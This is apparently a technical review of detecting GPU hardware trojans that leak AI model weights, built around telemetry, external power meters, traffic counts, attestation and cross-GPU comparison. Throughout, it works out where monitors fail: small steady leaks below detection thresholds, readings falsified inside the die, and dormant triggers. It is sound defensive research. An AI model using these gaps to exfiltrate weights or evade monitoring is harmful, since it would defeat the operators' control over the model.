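*Detecting Anomalies in Systems for AI Using Hardware Telemetry* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes Reveal, a system that looks for faults without being given any description of the program or the fault. Reveal collected about 150 types of measurement from each server every 100 ms, including GPU power, processor activity and network traffic. It then used three statistical methods to find the three-second windows that differed most from the rest of the same job. In one case, it showed that a job's data was in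 memory attached to the wrong processor. Fixing this shortened the job by 6%.

Ordinary telemetry exposed a problem that nobody had described in advance, which is encouraging for a defender. But Reveal typically flags the most unusual 1% of windows whether or not anything is wrong. With a new window every second, each method would flag 864 windows per server per day, and an engineer or another program would have to sort through them. A later version, Unveil, compares flagged windows with the patterns of known faults, but it would have no pattern for a new kind of trojan.

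Comparing a job with itself avoids the need for a clean baseline from another day. But Chen and colleagues acknowledge that Unveil may miss stable inefficiencies present from the start, and a steady leak would be hard to detect for the same reason.

Simpler telemetry can give much weaker results. *eACGM* (2025) grouped readings of GPU utilization, memory and temperature to detect when several programs were competing for the same GPU. It was right only 65% of the time, although competing programs should affect a GPU much more than a small leak would.

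### The nearest test of exfiltration

Benda, Kurshan and Franzon (2026) came closest to testing weight theft. Their paper, *Enhancing Edge AI System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller*, proposes a separate security chip, stacked with an AI chip to monitor it. To find out which readings would be useful, they recorded 20 measurements ten times a second on L40S GPUs, which can draw up to 350 watts. One of their six workloads simulated exfiltration by repeatedly copying a 1-gigabyte block from GPU memory to the server's main memory. The data didn't leave the server, and the GPU had no other work.

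The GPU drew 33.6 watts on average while copying, less than the 44.6 watts it drew when idle. Copying itself can't have saved energy, so the most likely cause is a difference in clock speed. The clock of the arithmetic units stayed at 210 megahertz during copying but moved between 0 and 1,755 megahertz on the idle GPU. The team may also have used different cards of the same model for the two recordings, and such cards can differ in power draw. On a GPU with a real workload, the workload would largely determine the clock speed, so a defender couldn't expect the same drop in power.

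The traffic reading is harder to explain. Benda and colleagues report that the GPU sent an average of 603 kilobytes a second over PCIe. At that rate, it would have sent only 181 megabytes during the five-minute recording, less than a fifth of one copy. The link can carry about 32 gigabytes a second in each direction, roughly 50,000 times the reported rate. The counter may have missed most of the traffic, the units may be wrong, or the copies may not have run as intended. Benda and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy.

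The reported rate was also slightly below the 627 kilobytes a second for the simulated inference workload, so traffic alone couldn't separate theft from inference. Benda and colleagues combine traffic with the unusually low power, and call the combination "uniquely diagnostic". That holds for the six workloads they recorded. But if a trojan copied data while the same GPU was running inference, both parts of the signature would be lost, because power would be well above the idle level and PCIe traffic would already be expected.

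The team didn't run the copies beside any real workload, so the experiment can't show how much a leak would change a busy GPU's readings. They also report no detection rate or false alarm rate for exfiltration, only that the six workloads form separate groups when plotted. They concede that hardware monitoring may have gaps for "stealthy, low-footprint threats like passive data exfiltration". They expect other parts of their proposed chip to fill those gaps, but have not tested those parts.

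### A small circuit beside a full workload

Most of the activity in these experiments either took over a GPU for seconds at a time or changed how its main program ran. In the L40S tests, simulated training raised power from 44.6 to 348.9 watts. Unveil took 34 seconds to detect a fault in which a power limit held GPUs to 100 watts. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter for a whole data center and detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a 1% false alarm rate. The main training job in that simulation accounted for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. By the earlier estimate, a trojan leaking 100 gigabits a second would add only about 5 watts to one GPU's power draw.

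A better training detector wouldn't solve this problem. If a trojan copies weights while a GPU runs inference, "inference" is still the right label for the GPU's work, so even a perfectly accurate classifier wouldn't raise an alarm.

A one-class detector could raise an alarm, because it checks only whether the readings look normal. But Kimpson's version would probably miss a steady leak. Its probe doesn't respond to constant current and loses sensitivity below 34 Hz, so it can't measure a constant rise in power. Its statistics also don't depend on the signal's overall strength. These choices work for training, which has a distinctive rhythm. A detector for steady leaks would need a sensor that measures total current and a baseline accurate to a few watts or less.

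Kimpson's scores also suggest that much smaller activity would be hard to detect. The threshold was 0.629, and permitted windows scored between 0.39 and 0.68. In the hidden run that looked most like permitted work, the lowest score was 0.658, only slightly above the threshold, even though training was meant to take half the GPU's time. Kimpson didn't test shares below a quarter. A leak that used 1% of the GPU's power might well score no higher than ordinary inference.

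Experiments with actual trojan circuits usually place the sensor much closer to them. *Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (2024) describes an earlier design in which a single coil covered the whole chip. It missed small trojans and needed more than 10,000 measurements to detect larger ones, because the coil also picked up activity from the rest of the chip. The paper's own design uses an array of sensors that can focus on one area at a time. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) notes that manufacturing differences and noise can mask a trojan's effect on power, and that irregular sampling can miss important events. All of these problems are worse with a GPU's board sensor, which gives one power figure for the entire card about ten times a second.

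## How can a defender check a chip whose own readings may be false?

Most of the detectors described so far rely on the GPU's own readings. A trojan inside the GPU might be able to change those readings before they leave the chip, so a defender can't assume they are true. The trojan's designer may see no need to change them, because a leak that adds between 0.05 and 5 watts is already hard to find in true readings. False readings could also expose the trojan if they don't match those from another meter.

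### From the sensor to the dashboard

A power reading starts at the resistors and monitoring chip described earlier, which sit on the circuit board, separate from the GPU die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. On an RTX 2060 Super, a gaming card that Yang and colleagues took apart, the monitoring chip came from another manufacturer. A trojan in the die can change how much current the card draws, but not what share of it passes through the resistors.

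A trojan could alter the number at the next step. Software on the server reads the GPU over PCIe, and on the card that link ends in the die. The reading therefore has to pass through the die before it reaches NVML, DCGM or a dashboard, which only copy it.

Temperatures and byte counts are even more exposed to falsification, because the GPU's own temperature sensors and link counters are inside the die. Some older and cheaper GPUs estimate power instead of measuring it. According to an Nvidia patent that Yang and colleagues cite, the estimate comes from signals that show how busy each part of the chip is. If a trojan's circuits don't feed those signals, the estimate leaves out their power even if nothing has falsified it.

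Reading the GPU through the server's management controller (BMC) doesn't necessarily help, because the numbers still come from the GPU module. The change log of OpenBMC, an open-source project that develops BMC software, describes a GPU power sensor for Nvidia's GB200 and a feature that gets temperature limits directly from the GPU. The BMC does bypass the server's operating system, so an intruder in the operating system can't edit its readings.

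On AMD's Alveo accelerator cards, a separate controller chip collects the sensor readings and sends them to the server's baseboard management controller (BMC) over its own connection. The server's main processor gets the same readings through the accelerator chip. A trojan in the accelerator could alter the main processor's copy but not the BMC's, so a defender could check for tampering by comparing the two.

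| Reading | What produces the number | Could a trojan in the GPU die falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPU temperature, PCIe and NVLink byte counts | Sensors and counters in the die | Yes |
| GPU power through NVML or DCGM | Separate sensor on the board, relayed by the die | Yes, when the die relays it |
| GPU power through the BMC | Usually the GPU module | Probably |
| Server power | Power supplies | No |
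| Rack power | Rack meter | No |
| Traffic leaving the server | Network card and switch port | No, unless those devices are also compromised |

### What a signature proves

In attestation, a device uses a cryptographic signature to prove its identity and the state of its software. A post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, outlines how it works on Hopper GPUs. The operator's software sends the GPU a nonce, a random number used only once, and a processor inside the GPU returns a signed report. The software checks that the report contains the nonce, which shows that it isn't a copy of an old one. It also checks the signature against the GPU's certificate and compares the "measurements" in the report with reference values from Nvidia.

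These "measurements" describe firmware and configuration and aren't sensor readings. Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the check establishes, including the status of the certificates, the driver and firmware versions, whether secure boot and debugging are on, and whether the measurements match. The list doesn't include power, temperature or traffic.

Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool described earlier, collects telemetry separately from attestation, its integrity check, so a GPU can pass the check and still send false power readings. Nvidia says a program on each server streams power and temperature readings to a cloud service, while the check runs once a day or on demand. The check works only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, although the tool also monitors Hopper.

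If the GPU signed its telemetry, an intruder on the server couldn't edit the records without being detected, because a valid signature would prove that a reading came from a particular GPU and hadn't been changed since it was signed. But if a trojan changed a reading before the GPU signed it, the false reading would still have a valid signature. A board sensor that signed its own readings with a separate key would provide measurements that the trojan couldn't change before signing, as long as the sensor itself could be trusted.

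Attestation covers some of the hardware. Nvidia warned that Hopper GPUs could fail the check after a legitimate repair that permanently disables a faulty memory channel by setting fuses in the chip, because older drivers didn't recognize the change. A trojan that altered a setting of this kind might also make the chip fail. But a trojan made by swapping logic gates at the foundry needn't change the fuses or the firmware.

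Nvidia also offers attestation for its recent network cards and its newest NVLink switch chip. As *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* explains, it verifies that the device is authentic and runs the expected software. This helps a defender who relies on these devices for an independent byte count, but it cannot detect changes in the silicon either.

### Timing the GPU from outside

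*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) studies what an outside tester can learn when neither the GPU nor its server is trustworthy. The tester sends the GPU a puzzle, checks the answer and times how long it took. Other work on the same GPU competes with the puzzle and delays the answer. The tester measures the total delay with their own clock, so a trojan can't falsify the measurement.

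Three puzzles can keep the chip busy. One searches for an input that gives a rare result, another multiplies large matrices, and the third repeats a calculation whose steps must happen in order. In tests on an H100 and a smaller T4, running a language model at the same time slowed the answers to the puzzles, and larger models generally slowed them more.

A fourth test checks what is in the GPU's memory. The tester fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a result that depends on the data. In 550 measurements, answers took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data had moved to the server's main memory. A 72-billion-weight model could not fit in the GPU's memory alongside the test data, so the delay revealed its presence.

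A trojan that copies weights would be much harder to detect this way. It can read the weights where they are already stored, so it needs hardly any memory of its own. Leaking 100 gigabits per second uses about 0.4% of an H100's memory bandwidth, so it might delay a puzzle limited by memory speed by about 0.4%. The search puzzle's solving times have a standard deviation as large as their average, because finding an answer is a matter of luck. Detecting a 0.4% delay at five-sigma confidence would therefore take about 1.6 million puzzles. The ordered calculation's times vary much less, but it depends on arithmetic units that a leak might not use.

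Monfared and colleagues didn't set alarm thresholds or measure error rates. The three busy puzzles raised power use and slowed the language model. The memory test had little effect on either, but it took up most of the GPU's memory.

### Meters outside the chip

An outside power meter can expose false readings if it measures the same GPU. Some supercomputers already have one for each accelerator. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (2026) describes sensors on the server boards of Frontier, an American supercomputer, that measure the power going into each AMD MI250X. They read slightly higher than the chips' own sensors because they measure before the last voltage conversion, but the difference is consistent. They are accurate to within 5% on Frontier and 1% on a newer system called Portage.

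A defender can tolerate even a 5% error in reported power if the error stays constant. On any one card, reported power follows true power almost exactly along a straight line, so the defender can fit that line for each GPU and check whether later readings depart from it. A trojan that lowers the reading only while it leaks would move the readings off the line, but if it has subtracted the same amount since installation, the fitted line already includes that amount, and the defender would mistake it for calibration error.

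Most data centers have meters only on whole servers or racks, and *A Beginner's Guide to Power and Energy Measurement and Estimation for Computing* (2024) notes that their readings are hard to attribute to one workload.

Suppose a defender has fitted a line for every GPU, and the remaining disagreement between each GPU and an outside meter scatters by 5 watts. A trojan then hides 20 watts of one GPU's draw. If N GPUs share the meter and their disagreements are independent, the total disagreement scatters by 5√N watts:

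| GPUs on the meter | Scatter of the total | Size of the 20-watt gap, in standard deviations | Independent readings needed to reach 5 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 W | 4 | 2 |
| 8 (a server) | 14 W | 1.4 | 13 |
| 72 (a dense rack) | 42 W | 0.5 | 113 |
| 10,000 (a building) | 500 W | 0.04 | About 16,000 |

The number of readings needed grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, or faster if the disagreements rise and fall together, as they might when a room warms up. The table leaves out the scatter added by fans, processors and storage on the same meter.

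A probe on each GPU avoids the sharing problem. *PowerSensor3* describes an open design that takes 20,000 readings a second. The parts, including three sensor modules, cost less than €100. The module for a power cable has a worst-case error of 5 watts. Much of that error is rapid noise, which averaging reduces, so slow drift would probably matter more in a search for a steady leak.

Parts for 10,000 GPUs would cost at most about €1 million, which is small compared with the price of the GPUs. Installation is the bigger obstacle. A GPU on a PCIe card can draw up to 75 watts through its slot as well as power through its cables, and measuring the slot requires a modified adapter between the card and the server. Yang and colleagues' external meter didn't cover the slot's 3.3-volt supply, so it could miss up to 10 watts. Many data center GPUs are instead modules that plug into a shared board, and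 a probe would have to be part of that board. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) also notes that external meters don't scale easily to large clusters.

Storing the data is another problem. With four modules, a probe sends two bytes from each of eight sensors 20,000 times a second, or about 28 gigabytes a day. Probes on 10,000 GPUs would produce 280 terabytes a day, so an operator would have to keep only summaries or put probes on only a sample of GPUs.

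Even when an outside meter gives a true power reading, a leak of 1 gigabit per second adds only about 0.05 watts to it. Traffic counts are more promising, because the defender can compare the bytes expected with the switch's count of bytes sent instead of the GPU's. Using a switch from another vendor makes it less likely that one attacker controls both devices, but doesn't rule it out, since different vendors often use the same foundry.

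### Fingerprinting chips

A defender can also test chips before trusting them. In side-channel fingerprinting, the defender records a chip's power draw, or another physical effect, while the chip runs a fixed test, then compares the result with what a clean chip should produce.

Agrawal and colleagues proposed an early version in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting* (2007). As Basak Chowdhury, Mahapatra and colleagues explain in *A Golden-Free Approach to Detect Trojans in COTS Multi-PCB Systems* (2023), the tester takes fingerprints from a few chips of the same type and then inspects those chips destructively. Every other chip must match those fingerprints. For data center GPUs, this means destroying several very expensive chips. The method also depends on the inspection finding any trojan, and some of the lookalike building blocks described earlier are hard to tell apart even under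 a microscope.

Later methods get the expected fingerprint by simulating the chip, so nobody has to destroy any chips. But a data center operator doesn't have Nvidia's design files, so only the manufacturer could do this for a GPU.

In *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026), Thummala, Winton and colleagues at Cornell University tested a cheaper way to screen chips. They recorded the power draw of a small microcontroller as it encrypted data, then trained a neural network on 1,600 recordings of its normal program and used another 400 to set the alarm threshold. Like other one-class detectors, theirs needs a chip that is known to be clean.

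They then loaded the same chip with altered programs. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal recordings, the detector flagged 93.2% of recordings from a program with four alterations. It did less evenly when they tested each alteration separately:

| Alteration | Recordings flagged at a 1% false alarm rate |
|---|---|
| Extra computation when the input starts with a particular byte | 100% |
| Delay after encryption, standing in for work such as exfiltration | 99.8% |
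| One flipped bit in each output | 52.6% |
| Hidden command that reveals a secret, never used in the test | 0% |

All of these were changes to software. The percentages come from recordings of one chip in one session, so they don't show how differences between chips would affect the detector. The 100% result is suspicious. If the inputs were random, the extra computation would have run in only about 1 recording in 256, so the detector may have responded to something else, such as a change in timing when the researchers recompiled the program.

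The hidden command is the most relevant case for trojans. Thummala and colleagues included it because they expected to miss it. They conclude that screening covers only the parts of a program that run during the test.

The monitor can also be on a neighboring chip. In *Guarding the Gatekeepers*, Chen, Guo and colleagues built sensors for cloud hardware on a reprogrammable chip. Each sensor contains a ring of logic gates that switches faster when the supply voltage rises, so counting its cycles shows how the voltage fluctuates. A neural network learned to recognize programs from these counts. It was 94% accurate when two programs ran on a PC that contained the sensor board. Accuracy fell to 88% on nine cases, some of which ran on the same chip as the sensor.

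In a second experiment, the network had to identify which of 18 small programs a simple processor was running. Its accuracy averaged just over 75% and ranged from 65% to 99%, compared with about 6% for guessing. The team tested neither a trojan nor a data center GPU. The results show that a sensor can detect a computer's activity without relying on the processor's own readings, but detecting a small leak while a program runs is much harder than telling two programs apart.

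### Boards and links that should match

Basak Chowdhury and colleagues compared devices with each other, so they did not need a clean reference. They connected several small computers, including Odroids, Raspberry Pis and an Nvidia Jetson, through a switch and two routers. They grouped boards with similar hardware and grouped links that joined the same kinds of board over the same number of hops. Members of a group should behave alike, so an outlier may have been tampered with.

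For power, the team ran the same program on four similar Odroids and calculated a distance between each pair of power recordings, allowing for small shifts in timing. The distances were between 11.6 and 22.4. When the team replaced one board with an older model to imitate a counterfeit, the older board's distances from the others were between 95 and 153. The team easily detected the replacement with an alarm threshold of 25, but that threshold was only just above the largest distance between unaltered boards. Six pairs of boards are too few to estimate a false alarm rate.

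Comparing network links gave similar results. When the team moved one board behind a router that spied on its traffic, the link's throughput no longer matched the others in its group. Comparing latency also revealed the change, but connection setup time was less useful.

Malicious software stood out in other readings. A program that kept emptying one board's cache, a small fast memory, raised that board's cache misses to about five times those of similar boards at a clock speed of 1 gigahertz, and to more than 50 times at 1.5 gigahertz. Another malicious program raised one board's temperature from 5% below a similar board's to 53% above it. The difference was larger at the lower clock speed because all the boards were already hot at the higher speed.

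None of the boards contained a chip with altered circuits, and the changes were large. The method also assumes that the measurements are trustworthy and that the attacker hasn't altered every board.

### Comparing GPUs in the same training job

Large training jobs suit this approach because many GPUs do nearly the same work at once. In data-parallel training, each GPU holds a copy of the same model, or the same part of it, and processes its own share of the data. The GPUs' power draw rises and falls together, so subtracting the group's average removes most of the variation they share.

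Suppose four GPUs are training a model and each reading is an average over a minute. Later, new training data raises every GPU's power by 40 watts, and GPU C starts a leak that adds 5 watts:

| GPU | Power before | Difference from average before | Power after | Difference from average after | Change in difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 612 W | +8 W | 652 W | +6.75 W | −1.25 W |
| B | 598 W | −6 W | 638 W | −7.25 W | −1.25 W |
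| C | 605 W | +1 W | 650 W | +4.75 W | +3.75 W |
| D | 601 W | −3 W | 641 W | −4.25 W | −1.25 W |

GPU C doesn't have the highest reading at either time. Subtracting the group average from each reading removes the 40-watt rise, and comparing each GPU's difference from the average with its earlier difference removes the permanent differences between chips. The leak then shows up as a change of 3.75 watts instead of 5, because it also raises the average by 1.25 watts. In a group of 1,000 GPUs, almost the full 5 watts would remain.

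Sensitivity can improve greatly. In the earlier example of a training step, power had a scatter of 240 watts. Without prediction or comparison, finding a 5-watt leak at five standard deviations would take 57,600 independent readings, or 16 hours at one per second. If subtracting the average left a scatter of 10 watts, 100 readings would be enough. A 0.05-watt leak would still need a million readings, or nearly 12 days, and drift would probably hide it.

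Comparing each GPU with its group's average also removes drift that affects the whole group, such as warmer cooling water, but not drift that affects only one server, such as a clogged filter or a failing fan. Differences in sensor calibration are harder to remove. If one GPU's sensor reads 5% high, a real rise of 40 watts looks like 42, and the extra 2 watts could be mistaken for a leak. The defender therefore needs to fit a line relating each GPU's readings to the group's average instead of subtracting one from the other. Each group must also contain only GPUs with the same role in the job, since GPUs that hold different parts of a model may do different amounts of work.

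ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, already compares machines this way to find faults. *Minder* (Deng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes its system, which reads monitoring data recorded every second, removes noise with a separate model for each kind of reading, and calculates how far each machine's readings are from those of the others. The system flags a machine only after it has remained the outlier for some time, which filters out brief disturbances.

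ByteDance had used Minder for over a year, on training jobs with up to thousands of machines. About 90% of its alarms identified a faulty machine, and its other published scores imply that it caught about 88% of faults. It reacted in 3.6 seconds on average. This is good evidence that comparing machines works at scale, but the faults were severe enough to slow or stop a whole job, and in most cases the unusual readings lasted more than five minutes. A leak could last much longer, which would help the defender, but its effect on each reading would be far smaller.

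### When the whole batch is infected

Comparison fails if every GPU carries the same trojan and leaks at the same rate. If a fraction f of the group adds L watts each, the infected GPUs stand out from the average by

L(1 − f)

watts. With a 5-watt leak and one infected GPU in 1,000, that is almost 5 watts. With half the GPUs infected, it is 2.5 watts, and the clean GPUs fall 2.5 watts below the average, so the comparison alone doesn't show which half is infected. If all of them are infected, it is zero.

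A defender can reduce this risk by buying GPUs from several production batches and mixing them within each job. Suppose a job uses 500 GPUs from each of two batches, and power varies between chips with a standard deviation of 15 watts. The difference between the two batch averages has a standard error of about 0.95 watts, so a leak that adds 5 watts to every chip in one batch would shift that difference by more than five standard errors. Detecting a 0.05-watt leak at five standard errors would take 4.5 million GPUs from each batch.

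However, batches can differ for harmless reasons, such as a change in the manufacturing process or a new supplier of resistors. A gap of a few watts is a reason to inspect some chips, but it doesn't prove that they contain a trojan. Mixing batches doesn't help if the attacker changed the chip's design, because every batch would then contain the trojan.

Accelerators from different vendors are less likely to share a trojan. Their power readings aren't directly comparable, but their traffic can be, because the amount of data a training job exchanges depends mainly on the model and how engineers divide it across chips. A second vendor's chips could also regenerate a language model's answers to check the originals for hidden data. Rounding would cause more false alarms than with matching chips, since different GPU models produce small, characteristic differences in their results, as Monfared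 and colleagues note.

### Tests on a quiet machine

A test with a known workload can reveal a trojan even if every GPU has it, as long as the trojan leaks during the test. The operator takes a server out of service, stops its other traffic, and runs a fixed program on fixed data at a fixed clock speed. External meters measure the server's power, and a switch counts the bytes in its network traffic.

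Traffic is the more useful reading here because the correct byte count is known to be close to zero, even without a clean GPU for comparison. Power is harder to judge because the operator may not know what a clean GPU would draw. But repeated runs can be very consistent, with a scatter of just 0.44 watts over ten seconds in the A100 experiment described earlier, so comparing them is a good way to detect a leak that starts between two tests.

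The tests should vary so that an attacker can't prepare for a particular one. For this reason, Basak Chowdhury and colleagues kept their test programs secret and changed clock speeds and other settings, and Monfared and colleagues chose random times. A test should also resemble real work closely enough to set off a trojan that leaks only while a model is running. Testing each GPU for an hour a month would use about 0.14% of a data center's capacity.

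### Trojans that haven't started

A trojan passes every test run before something triggers it, because until then it sends no bytes and its idle circuits draw too little power for these meters to detect. Meters outside the chip don't help at this stage, because the chip's own readings are still accurate.

Running more tests hardly improves the odds of triggering a trojan. If it activates only on one particular 64-bit value, finding that value at a billion tries a second would take up to 585 years. Some triggers, such as a date or an outside command, may never occur in a test.

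A passed test covers only the conditions and period tested. If the trojan starts later, the operator can compare new readings with earlier clean ones, if they were stored. Readings are most reliable when they come from meters and switches that the GPU can't influence. Those instruments need to keep running between tests, because a leak could copy a large model in seconds and then stop.
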